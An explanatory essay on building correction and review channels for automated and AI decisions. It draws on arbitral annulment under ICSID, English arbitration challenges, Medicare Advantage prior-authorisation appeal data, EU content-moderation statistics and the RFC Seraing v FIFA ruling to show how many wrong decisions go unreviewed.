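# Designing correction channels for AI decisions that face little or no later review

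## Final decisions, appeals and annulment

AI systems now make many decisions that used to go through a moderator, a benefits officer or an engineer, such as disabling accounts, stopping payments and deleting files on a user's behalf. An organisation that hands over such decisions usually keeps a correction channel, which is the whole process by which someone notices a wrong decision, checks it and repairs the harm. Many decisions never enter this channel and are effectively final, meaning that nobody reviews them afterwards, even if a right of appeal exists on paper.

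The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, received more than 750 eligible public comments for *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first ruling on a permanent account ban. Many commenters had lost accounts themselves. They wrote that they could not appeal or never received an explanation, and that no human seemed to have been involved in the decision, even on appeal. The Board cannot hear such complaints as appeals. It heard this case only because Meta referred it, and it upheld the ban. Arise TV's *Meta AI under fire over vile child exploitation accusations* describes a user named David who appealed and lost. After journalists raised his case with Meta in July 2025, the company restored his account within hours and apologised. A student in BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* lost her Instagram account for two weeks under the policy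 on child sexual exploitation. Instagram never told her which post had broken the rules, so she had nothing specific to contest.

In benefits cases, claimants' own circumstances often keep them from appealing. Suppose an agency's software stops a disabled claimant's payment after matching the file to somebody else's wages. The agency sends a letter giving the claimant a month to appeal. The claimant may have moved house, may not understand the reason code, or may spend the month finding money for rent. Once the deadline passes, the decision stands, even though the law gave the claimant a full right of appeal.

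A software agent can make a decision final by carrying it out. For example, an agent told to clear temporary files might delete a folder holding the only copy of some records, and the user might not notice until weeks later, after the storage system has overwritten the data. A reviewer could still find that the deletion was wrong, but could not restore the records.

Fully reviewing every decision would use up much of what automation saved. A narrow check takes less work because it looks only for a short list of defects. Each listed defect is a ground, meaning a reason the checker can set the decision aside. Two numbers describe how well any check performs. The miss rate is the share of bad decisions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions it stops. If 100 of 1,000 decisions are bad and a check stops 60 of them and 9 of the 900 sound ones, its miss rate is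 40% and its false-alarm rate is 1%.

Arbitration has long used narrow checks. An arbitral tribunal decides a dispute in place of a court, and in most legal systems the losing side cannot appeal its award. But a court or a special committee can set the award aside on a few grounds, without deciding the dispute again. Unlike most people affected by AI decisions, the parties to an arbitration agreed to this arrangement, but the method of review can be studied separately from their consent.

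### Appeal and annulment

A reviewer hearing an appeal considers whether the decision was right. In annulment proceedings, the reviewer checks only for a few listed defects and sets the decision aside if it has one. The difference matters most when a decision is wrong but has none of these defects, because only an appeal can then correct it.

In the stopped-benefit example, suppose the software counted one month's wages twice and so put the claimant over the income limit. An officer hearing an appeal would redo the sum and restore the payment. An officer with power only to annul would check whether the software had authority to stop this kind of payment, whether the claimant had a chance to respond and whether the letter gave reasons. If all three were true, the stop would stand despite the error. But if the regulations let the software suspend payments but not end them, and it ended this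 one, the same officer could annul the decision without knowing anything about the claimant's wages.

The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that administers arbitrations between foreign investors and states, keeps unusually full records of how annulment works. According to ICSID's *Updated Background Paper on Annulment* (2024), a party normally has 120 days from the award to apply for annulment and must state its grounds in detail. ICSID then appoints a committee of three people, none of whom sat on the tribunal. The committee considers only the grounds in the application and does not reweigh the evidence. In a 1989 case between a shipping company and Guinea, the committee held that a tribunal has met its duty to give reasons if a reader can follow it "from Point A. to Point B.", even if it made an error of fact or law on the way. The committee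 in a 2010 dispute between a hotel group and Egypt said it would leave a tenable award in place even if it thought the award was wrong in law.

An appeal body can usually replace a wrong decision with the right one, but an ICSID annulment committee can only cancel the award, in whole or in part. Either party may then take the dispute to a new tribunal, which is free to disagree with the committee's reasoning and may reach the same result as before. Parties had started 11 such proceedings by the end of 2023. Committees have held that they may decline to annul an award if the defect did no serious harm to either party.

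The ICSID Convention, the treaty behind the Centre, provides four remedies besides annulment. The tribunal can correct a clerical or arithmetical error in its award, decide a question it overlooked, explain what the award means, or revise the award when a decisive new fact comes to light. The double-counted wages might well qualify as an arithmetical error, which the tribunal could correct without annulment. A designer who copies the annulment grounds but omits these simpler remedies will build a harsher system than the original.

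### The grounds

Article 52 of the ICSID Convention lists five grounds for annulment, and committees have treated the list as exhaustive. ICSID reviewed 125 annulment decisions up to the end of 2023, and the table shows how many of them involved a party relying on each ground.

| Ground | Typical case | Decisions in which a party relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Improper constitution of the tribunal | An arbitrator who does not meet the nationality or independence requirements | 16 |
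| Manifest excess of powers | A ruling on a matter outside the parties' agreement, or a failure to apply the law they chose | 121 |
| Corruption of a tribunal member | An arbitrator who takes outside payment or instructions | 0 |
| Serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure | A party who had no chance to answer a decisive point | 99 |
| Failure to state reasons | An award whose reasoning contradicts itself or leaves a gap that a reader cannot bridge | 115 |

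The closest equivalent of manifest excess of powers for AI decisions is excess of mandate, meaning that a decision went beyond what law, published rules or a user's instruction authorised. The ICSID ground applies only when the excess is manifest, which most committees take to mean obvious, clear or self-evident, so that a reader can see it without an elaborate analysis of the award. Some also require the excess to be serious.

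None of the five grounds concerns the outcome itself. A properly appointed and honest tribunal could stay within its powers, hear both sides, give clear reasons and still order something intolerable, and Article 52 would offer no remedy. Two other texts that govern international arbitration do provide one. The New York Convention of 1958 is the treaty under which courts in most countries enforce foreign awards. Its Article V(2)(b) lets a court refuse to recognise or enforce an award if that would be contrary to its country's public policy. The UNCITRAL Model Law is a template statute that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 1985 for national legislatures to enact. Its Article 34 lets a court at the place of arbitration set aside an award that conflicts with that state's public policy. English law has a similar ground, which Nigeria used in 2023 to defeat an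 award worth about $11 billion to the company P&ID.

A refusal under the New York Convention blocks the award in one country, and the winner may try to enforce it in another. Setting aside under the Model Law annuls the award where it was made. Under both texts, the court can raise public policy on its own initiative, but the party resisting the award must prove grounds such as lack of notice or excess of authority. The court's power to raise a ground itself matters for AI decisions because the person harmed may never complain. A narrow check based on Article 52 alone would catch defects of authority and procedure, but it would need a separate public policy ground to catch an outcome that is intolerable however the system reached it.

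### A narrowness that the drafters chose

The drafters of Article 52 of the ICSID Convention knew that a narrow review would let some errors stand. They started from a 1953 text by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The Commission had ruled out any appeal against an award and allowed challenges only "within rigidly fixed limits". The World Bank's first working paper for the Convention, in 1962, had no annulment provision. A second draft the next year copied the Commission's three grounds: excess of powers, corruption, and serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure, which then included failure to give reasons. An accompanying comment explained that the procedure was not an appeal and did not require consideration of the merits.

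Legal experts from many countries discussed this draft in Addis Ababa, Santiago, Geneva and Bangkok between December 1963 and May 1964, and disagreed about how broad the grounds for annulment should be. A German expert feared that losing parties would use annulment to frustrate awards, and proposed that only a "manifest" excess of powers should count. Others wanted to add serious misapplication of the law as a ground. Aron Broches, the World Bank's general counsel and chairman of the meetings, opposed this. He said that a mistake of law, like a mistake of fact, was "an inherent risk in judicial or arbitral decision", and the draft provided no appeal against it. But a Lebanese expert pointed out that if the parties agree on one country's law and the tribunal applies another's, the tribunal has broken their agreement, and the award could be annulled for that reason.

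In late 1964, a committee of experts representing the Bank's member governments voted on the disputed points. A proposal to strike out "manifestly" lost by 23 votes to 11, and one to add "manifestly incorrect application of the law" as a ground lost by 17 to 8. The committee also declined to replace "corruption" with broader terms such as "misconduct", or to mention a fair hearing expressly. But it did widen the scope for annulment by no longer letting parties agree to do without reasons, as the draft had. An award without reasons is therefore always open to annulment.

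The 17 to 8 vote is the more instructive for anyone designing a check. It meant that a tribunal could get the law obviously wrong and its award would still stand. The committee accepted a higher miss rate, meaning that more awards that were wrong in law would survive, in return for fewer disruptions to sound awards. The record shows that the choice was deliberate, but not that it would suit other decisions. The drafters had in mind states and investors with lawyers to argue for them, and arbitrators whom the Convention requires to be people of recognised competence.

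### How seldom awards fall

ICSID (2026) counted 523 awards under the Convention by the end of 2025. Committees had annulled 26 of them (5%), 17 in part and 9 in full. They had rejected 119 applications for annulment, and another 48 proceedings had ended without a decision. The annulment rate was 13% for awards up to 2000, though this reflects just four annulments among 31 awards. It was 8% in the following decade, 3% between 2011 and 2020, and 4% from 2021 to 2025.

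The annulment rate depends considerably on the denominator. The 26 annulments are 18% of the 145 applications on which committees ruled. Success also varies by ground. Parties relied on excess of powers in 121 of the 125 decisions to the end of 2023 and won full or partial annulment on that ground in 12, about one in ten. Serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure succeeded in five of 99 attempts. Improper constitution of the tribunal has succeeded once, over undisclosed connections between an arbitrator and an expert in the case.

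English courts hear comparable challenges under the Arbitration Act 1996. Section 67 covers a tribunal's lack of jurisdiction and section 68 covers serious irregularity. The table groups outcomes from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (2026) by the legal year in which each application arrived.

| Applications | Total | Succeeded, at least in part | Failed | Ended or paused without a ruling, or moved to another court | Pending |
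|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 67, 2024–25 | 21 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Section 68, 2024–25 | 48 | 0 | 13 | 9 | 26 |
| Section 67, 2023–24 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Section 68, 2023–24 | 39 | 8 | 7 | 18 | 6 |

No challenge from 2024–25 had succeeded when the court reported, but more than half were still pending, and weak cases may well finish first because judges can dismiss them without a hearing. The previous year's figures are more complete. Of the 15 section 68 applications that had reached a ruling, eight had succeeded in part. The court describes the success rate as low, which is fair as a share of all 39 applications but less so as a share of rulings. Neither rate is comparable with ICSID's 5%, which is a share of awards, because most arbitration in London is private and nobody publishes the number of awards that went unchallenged.

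The same court also hears true appeals on points of law, under section 69. It received 73 applications in 2024–25, more than for either type of annulment. A party generally needs the court's permission to appeal, which judges had refused in 21 cases and granted in 18.

### What a low rate leaves open

A 5% annulment rate does not by itself show whether a system is sound or ineffective. Suppose that a check examines 1,000 decisions and sets aside 50. If 50 decisions were bad and the check found all of them, its miss rate is zero. If 200 were bad and it found only 50 of them, its miss rate is 75%. If only 20 were bad, and the check caught 10 of them but also set aside 40 sound decisions, its miss rate is 50% and its false-alarm rate is about 4%.

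The general relation is simple. Let *b* be the share of decisions that are bad, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share set aside, *r*, is then

*r* = *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*

An institution that publishes only *r* omits three other numbers needed to judge the check. To find them, somebody has to examine a sample of the decisions the check let through, as well as those it stopped.

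ICSID's record could have several explanations. Its tribunals may make few serious errors. A committee in a 2022 case between a Cypriot bank and Greece reasoned similarly, but it relied on a presumption about well-qualified arbitrators rather than on evidence. The annulment test may also be so strict that defective awards survive it, and its strictness seems to depend on who applies it. Committees disagree on whether a gross misapplication of the law can amount to a failure to apply it. Three energy companies won awards against Argentina after its financial crisis of 2001–02, and Argentina challenged each award for failure to apply the proper law. The table in ICSID's *Annulment Grounds in Concluded Proceedings* records that this argument failed in CMS but succeeded in Enron and Sempra.

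A low annulment rate may also reflect deterrence, either of poor decisions or of applications. Arbitrators who know that a committee may read their award have a reason to hear both parties and explain themselves, in which case a low rate would be a sign of success. But cost may also keep people with good grounds from applying. *ICSID Committee Won't Annul $110.7M Award Against Peru In Electricity Row* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that Peru had to pay more than $1.9 million in fees and costs after a failed application in which the committee found little worse than a slight lack of "procedural courtesy". Expense has evidently not deterred most large litigants, since parties had begun 194 annulment proceedings by the end of 2023, against a total of 434 awards. Benefit claimants and banned users are in a much weaker position, and if few of them complain, that may only mean that complaining is hard.

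Anyone who sets a target miss rate for a check needs to define a "bad" decision first. A narrow check might find every decision that exceeded the decision-maker's mandate and still pass most decisions that were merely mistaken. Its miss rate would then be low against its own grounds but high against error in general. Both figures are legitimate, but a claimant who wants to know how likely a wrong decision is to survive needs the second. A check can also work only on the decisions that reach it. If only one in a hundred people with a bad decision reaches the checker, the correction channel as a whole has a miss rate of 99%, even if the checker never errs.

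## Measuring how many decisions are never reviewed

To learn how often wrong decisions survive, an organisation has to start counting at the decision. A count that starts at the complaint leaves out everyone who never complained, and in both American health cover and European content moderation they are the large majority. The first procedure in designing a correction channel is therefore to follow one batch of decisions through a funnel and record how many remain at each stage:

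1. Decisions. Take every adverse decision from a fixed period, such as all the payments an agency stopped in March, and mark those that software made without a person.
2. Notices. Count the decisions for which the person affected received a notice giving the reason.
3. Complaints. Count the decisions that somebody contested, including any complaint that the organisation rejected as late.
4. Reviews. Count the complaints on which a reviewer reached a conclusion.
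5. Reversals. Count the decisions that the reviewer changed, and note whether the original file already supported the change or the person supplied new evidence.

A large drop in cases before the notice stage suggests that notices went to wrong addresses or that nobody announced the penalties. A large drop between notice and complaint suggests either that complaining is hard or that most people accept the decision, and an agency can't tell which from the counts alone. All the counts have to cover the same batch of decisions. If an agency divides this year's reversals by this year's decisions while its caseload is growing, the rate will be misleading, because some of the reversals concern last year's decisions.

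### Medicare Advantage in 2024

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. The table shows what happened to the requests they decided in 2024. Its figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation, which used data that insurers reported to the federal regulator.

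| Stage | Number | Share of denials |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | – |
| Denials, full or partial | 4.1 million | 100% |
| Notices received | Not reported | – |
| Appeals | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Reversals, full or partial | about 380,000 | 9.3% |
| Denials upheld on appeal | about 90,000 | 2.2% |
| Denials with no appeal | about 3.6 million | 88.5% |

Insurers overturned 80.7% of the denials that reached an appeal. That figure does not reveal how many of the other 3.6 million were wrong, but it does set limits. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appealed, *v* the reversal rate on appeal, and *u* the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every reversal corrected an error and every upheld denial was sound, the share of all denials that were bad is

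*b* = *av* + (1 − *a*)*u*

The lowest possible value of *b*, with *u* at zero, is 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9%. The highest, with *u* at one, is about 98%. The gap is always 1 − *a*, the share that nobody appealed. It depends only on how many decisions reach reviewers, so more careful reviewers would not narrow it.

The next table shows how much turns on *u*. Its last column is the miss rate of the whole correction channel.

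| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share of all denials | Miss rate of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 380,000 | 9% | 0% |
| 5% | 560,000 | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 1.1 million | 27% | 66% |
| 81%, as among appealed denials | 3.3 million | 81% | 89% |
| 100% | 4.0 million | 98% | 91% |

Even if only 5% of the unappealed denials were wrong, about 180,000 wrong decisions would remain in place. The range of possible error rates can be wider for a single insurer. Members of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan and their doctors appealed 1.6% of its denials and won 51% of those appeals, so the share of its denials that were wrong could be anywhere between 1% and 99%.

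Both assumptions behind the formula may be wrong. If some upheld denials were errors, the upper limit rises to 100%. The lower limit falls if some reversals did not correct an error, and KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. The 3.6 million may also slightly overstate the number of effectively final denials, since insurers sometimes find their own mistakes without an appeal.

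### Why the 2025 figures look different

A 2024 federal rule now also requires insurers to post prior authorisation statistics on their own websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first year's data. In Medicare Advantage, insurers denied 12% of standard requests and 10% of urgent ones in 2025, and reversed 67% of the standard denials that were appealed. Comparing these figures with the 2024 denial rate of 7.7% and reversal rate of 80.7% might give the impression that insurers became much stricter in a year.

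Much of the difference may come from the method. The 2024 data cover the whole market and count requests. The 2025 data cover six large insurers with 69% of enrolment, and KFF weighted each insurer by membership because most did not publish request counts. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If the two had equal membership, they would together deny 6.4% of requests, but weighting by membership would give 8.5%. The 2025 appeal figures also leave out urgent requests, unlike those for 2024.

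The 2025 data have a more serious gap for measuring finality. Insurers must publish the share of appeals that succeeded but not the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate *a* or the limits on *b*. An insurer that reports a reversal rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. In July 2026 the regulator told insurers it expects them to include the underlying counts, and it has proposed a rule that would require this.

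Neither dataset shows how many denials AI made. KFF notes that insurers use AI to review requests, but the data they report do not separate AI decisions from staff decisions. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of AI.

### Who appeals, and what they add

The 81% reversal rate may not apply to the denials that nobody appealed, because people choose whether to appeal. A doctor who knows that a scan meets the coverage rules has good reason to contest a refusal, while one who sent a speculative request may let it go. This would make *u* lower than *v*. But illness, confusion or lack of help can also keep people with strong cases from appealing, which would raise *u*.

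The appeal rate can't reliably correct for this. In 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest reversal rate of the large insurers. If people contested only their best cases, an insurer with few appeals should lose most of them.

People also add evidence when they appeal, so the reviewer may see a different file from the one that led to the denial. The added evidence does not prove that the first decision was sound. In one case from a federal audit, a cancer patient's doctor submitted more information and won approval for a CT scan five weeks after first asking. The auditors' physicians found that the original request had been sufficient. An insurer might well have recorded this in its own statistics as a case of missing paperwork.

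Reversal rates can also depend on the reviewer's incentives. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may prefer to reverse a denial before it reaches that stage, particularly if they expect few appeals. Medicaid managed care and the insurance marketplaces have no such automatic step, and insurers there reversed only 47% and 43% of appealed denials in 2025. The groups of patients also differ, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, a reversal rate can change when the rules for the next stage change, even if the quality of first decisions stays the same.

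### What a random sample found

Estimating *u* requires examining unappealed decisions. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and 247 of these were eligible. Coding experts checked each file against Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians judged medical need where the rules required it. If the first physician thought a treatment necessary, the case counted against the insurer only if a panel of three agreed. If the first physician thought it unnecessary, the case normally did not count against the insurer. This difference in review may bias the estimate slightly in the insurers' favour.

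An estimated 13.3% of the denied requests met the coverage rules (95% confidence interval, 8.9% to 19.3%). That is about 1,630 wrong denials in one week. Insurers had reversed only about 340 of them within three months, leaving roughly four in five in place. In the sample, every wrong denial that went to appeal ended in approval, so the appeal stage worked well on the cases it received. The wrong denials still in place were ones that people had not appealed.

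In 2019, as in later years, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed. Applying that rate to all denials would have given an error rate about six times too high. Still, 13% of denials is a substantial share. America's Health Insurance Plans, the industry's trade group, responded that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). On that basis, wrong denials come to about 0.7% of all requests. Both percentages are correct, but 13% is the relevant one for a patient whose request has been denied.

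The audit also gives a rough idea of how many reversals correct a real error. People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, so insurers must have reversed at least 6% of all denials. In the audit, only 2.8% of denials involved requests that met the coverage rules and were reversed within three months. New evidence on appeal could explain the difference, but the audit's estimate has an interval from 1.4% to 5.7% and covers fewer insurers, so the comparison is weak evidence on this question.

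The definition of a wrong denial was in dispute because insurers based many denials on their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. Medicare's coverage rules contained no such condition, but the regulator's guidance was too vague for HHS OIG to say whether insurers could add one. Since 2024, insurers have had to follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare where these exist. The 13% is therefore the best available estimate for 2019 but a poor guide to the present. It is also little help in estimating how often AI wrongly denies care, because HHS OIG traced some errors to staff and some to badly programmed claims systems but did not attribute any share of the denials to AI.

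### Care after a hospital stay

Two newer HHS OIG reports, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, examine requests for care after a hospital stay. They cover 19 insurers in June 2024, which had about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95%* (2026). The last column of the table uses the same formula as before.

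| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |

Skilled nursing has by far the highest reversal rate, but its lower limit is only slightly above the others because so few people appealed. HHS OIG concluded that the 95% reversal rate raises concerns about uncontested denials. That is a good reason to sample those denials, but unlike the 2022 audit, the reports do not give an error rate for them.

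The averages also hide large differences. Reversal rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth, handled half of all skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers decided for themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. An insurer that measured only its overall reversal rate would miss a problem concentrated in one contractor, just as an agency would miss a problem concentrated in one of its software systems. These figures separate denials by insurer and contractor but don't show whether AI made them.

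### Content moderation in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives users a right to contest moderation decisions through a platform's internal complaints system. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The announcement does not include the total number of decisions platforms made in that period.

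The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* gives a partial answer. The DSA requires platforms to explain each restriction in a statement of reasons and to send a copy to the Commission. At the start of September 2026, the database listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. The total varies widely, and kamanda's *The Hidden Patterns in 10 Billion Content Moderation Decisions* reports more than 10 billion for an earlier six-month period. Marketplaces account for much of the total. A separate site that regroups the same records, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, puts Google Shopping's removals of product listings alone at hundreds of millions a month. A trader who loses one listing among thousands is in a very different position from someone who loses a personal account.

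A narrower count covers only social media. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers all 630 million statements that eight large platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, filed for the second half of 2025. The table scales each count to two years, on the rough assumption that volumes stayed constant.

| Basis for the number of decisions | Decisions in two years | Share contested | Share reversed |
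|---|---|---|---|
| All platforms, at the 2026 rate | 15 billion | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| All platforms, at the earlier, higher rate | 40 billion | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Eight social media platforms | 2.5 billion | 6.5% | 2.0% |

The last row probably overstates how often users complain, because it divides complaints about all platforms by the decisions of only eight. The database also leaves out many decisions by those eight. The platforms' own transparency reports for the period list about 794 million actions taken on their own initiative under their terms and conditions, but the database has only 625 million. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions on users' content but filed statements for fewer than 200,000, and X reported 21 million and filed none. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that platforms used different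 formats and categories until the first standardised reports, which makes the complaint total less reliable too.

On any of these bases, users left more than nine in ten decisions uncontested. With 1.1% contested, the share of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99%. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which proposes a way to bound moderation quality from records that platforms already hold, treats a reversal as an error the platform has conceded. It notes that counting reversals still understates the errors, because out-of-court dispute bodies overturned 52% of the closed cases they reviewed in early 2025, though few people use these bodies and those who do are self-selected.

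Outsiders cannot easily repeat the American audit here because the statements contain only metadata. A researcher cannot retrieve the post and judge whether it broke the rules. Platforms publish the precision of their automated systems, meaning the share of flagged items that were violations. Facebook's figure is 96%. If the remaining 4% applied to all 172 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative in six months, nearly seven million would have been wrong. But precision depends on who decides what counts as a violation. A platform that counted every uncontested removal as correct would report high precision even if many of those removals were mistakes.

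The database has a field for automation, and the Commission puts the share of fully automated decisions at 43%. This is a much better indication than anything in the Medicare data, but it depends on how platforms fill in the field. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, even though it had usually acted on the day the content appeared. "Fully automated" may include simple keyword filters as well as AI models. The total of 165 million contested decisions isn't broken down by automation, so it can't be used to tell whether users contest automated decisions more often, or win more often when they do.

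### Why people do not complain

Some people never learn that there was a decision. A platform can make a post less visible without removing it, and if it fails to send the required notice, the user may see only that fewer people reply. Others receive a notice too vague to answer, like the Instagram user who never found out which post had broken the rules. The funnel needs a separate count of notices because, without one, an organisation will treat people who didn't know about a decision as though they had agreed with it.

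Complaining also takes time and money, sometimes more than the decision is worth. One insurer in the 2022 audit refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Buying the walker may have been easier than appealing. For larger claims, the obstacle is often delay. Patients who appealed a skilled nursing denial waited six days on average, and 17% waited ten days or more. These figures come from *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, a statement by the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL that draws on HHS OIG's findings. Many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge while they remain in hospital, so some may accept a lower level of care and go home.

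Others can't appeal because they missed the deadline, like the claimant in the stopped-benefit example. In most statistics, they look the same as people who accepted the decision. An agency could identify some of them by counting late complaints separately. It could also record how many people start an appeal form and abandon it.

The design of the complaints system can add further obstacles. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's commitments to make its complaints systems on Facebook and Instagram easier to reach. They became binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to comply. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users previously needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content,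 which Meta has promised to cut to two. Those figures are for reporting other people's posts, not for appeals. If appeals rise after Meta changes its complaints systems, the increase will give some idea of how many people the old design deterred.

People may also not know that software made the decision. Someone who believes an official weighed the case may be more inclined to accept the result, and will not think to ask whether the system matched the wrong record. Even a person who does know sees only one decision, while a software fault can affect hundreds. In one case from the 2022 audit, an insurer's system chose the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider and refused a $108 payment. The insurer discovered the fault only when HHS OIG asked for the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

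## Deciding whether a narrow check is enough

The main objection to using arbitration as a model for AI decisions concerns consent:

1. Narrow review of an arbitral award is fair because the parties chose the tribunal and gave up their right to appeal.
2. People subject to AI decisions did not choose the decision-maker and did not give up an appeal.
3. Narrow review of AI decisions therefore lacks the justification it has in arbitration.

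The conclusion follows, but it is only that consent does not justify narrow review, and something else still could. To rule out narrow review for AI decisions, a critic would also have to show that only consent can justify it.

The parties' consent to arbitration explains why the loser has no appeal, but not why ICSID tribunals must give reasons for their awards, or why courts can refuse to enforce an award on public policy grounds, whatever the parties agreed.

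People vary in how much choice they have over which AI makes decisions about them. A benefit claimant has none, because only one agency pays the benefit. A social media user accepted the terms of service but could not negotiate them. A person who installs a software agent and gives it a task comes closest to a party in arbitration, and can switch to another agent if it performs badly. But if the agent deletes a shared folder, colleagues who never agreed to use it also lose their files. Most people also lack a neutral decision-maker. Parties to an arbitration usually help to appoint the tribunal, whereas the agency or platform builds or buys the AI system that it uses.

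### RFC Seraing v FIFA

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Royal Football Club Seraing SA v Fédération internationale de football association (FIFA)* (2025) deals with involuntary arbitration. In 2015, the Belgian club RFC Seraing sold an investment company a share of its economic rights over four players, such as income from future transfers, for €350,000. FIFA, football's world governing body, bans such deals. It fined the club 150,000 Swiss francs and barred it from registering players for four consecutive registration periods. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne upheld the sanctions with slight changes, and Switzerland's highest court left the award in place. Two Belgian courts then treated the award as final and declined to examine whether FIFA's ban complied with EU law.

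The Court of Justice held on 1 August 2025 that they should not have done so. People can waive access to the courts only if the waiver is free, lawful and unequivocal. A club that wants to play organised football has to accept FIFA's rules, which send disputes to CAS and generally forbid going to ordinary courts. The Court therefore regarded the arbitration as imposed, even if the club had formally agreed to it. Like a large platform, FIFA writes the rules, supervises compliance and punishes breaches by a large and open-ended group of people.

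The Court accepted that a formal agreement may not amount to real consent, but it did not conclude that imposed arbitration needs a full appeal. It found that a sports body can have legitimate reasons to impose arbitration, such as treating similar disputes alike, and that courts may limit their review of the award. But a court must be able to examine in depth whether the award is consistent with EU public policy, at the request of the person affected or on its own initiative. If it finds a conflict, it must be able to do more than declare one, because it may need to award damages or order the conduct to stop. It must also be able to grant interim relief (temporary protection while the case continues) and to disregard any rule that prevents this.

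Consent seems to affect the depth of review less than one might expect. Wolters Kluwer's *The CJEU's Judgment in RFC Seraing v. FIFA* points out that the Court set the same standard of review for sports awards as for others. People who had no choice get extra protection mainly through access to a court and the remedies available there.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends. Wolters Kluwer's commentary argues that the added protections must apply to any obligatory arbitration, including disputes within company groups. Verfassungsblog's *Game, Set, Review* (2025) predicts little effect outside sport, because the Court stressed the special position of sports bodies. The ruling does not bind AI decisions under either reading, but designers can use it as a worked example of limited review without consent.

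The ruling supports a narrow check as the last stage after a proper hearing, but gives little support to a narrow check as the only review a person gets. RFC Seraing had already been through FIFA's disciplinary process, an appeal to CAS and a challenge before a Swiss court, while people subject to an effectively final AI decision have usually had no hearing.

### Few grounds, examined in depth

The ruling separates the number of grounds a check covers from how thoroughly the checker examines each one, though designers often treat these as a single feature. An ICSID committee can annul an award on five grounds, but it acts on an excess of powers only if the excess is manifest. The Court of Justice requires close examination of a single ground. A court must be able to review how the tribunal interpreted the relevant rules, what consequences it drew from them and how it classified the facts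 under them.

Suppose an agency's narrow check has one ground, that the claimant had no chance to respond before the payment stopped. In a shallow check, a reviewer would look for a log entry showing that the system sent a letter. In a deep check, the reviewer would also find out whether the letter went to the right address, whether it identified the wages in question and whether anybody read the reply. Both checks are equally narrow, but the deep one would catch many more failures.

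A deep check of a vague ground can turn into an appeal. Brenninkmeijer, in *Once Upon a Time in RFC Seraing*, argues that the public policy ground exists to protect fundamental values, not to ensure that arbitrators apply the law correctly, and that the RFC Seraing ruling blurs this distinction. The concern is reasonable because EU public policy includes competition law and free movement, which cover much business activity. An agency that adopted "the decision must be fair" as a ground would have the same problem, so it can safely examine a ground in depth only if the ground is specific.

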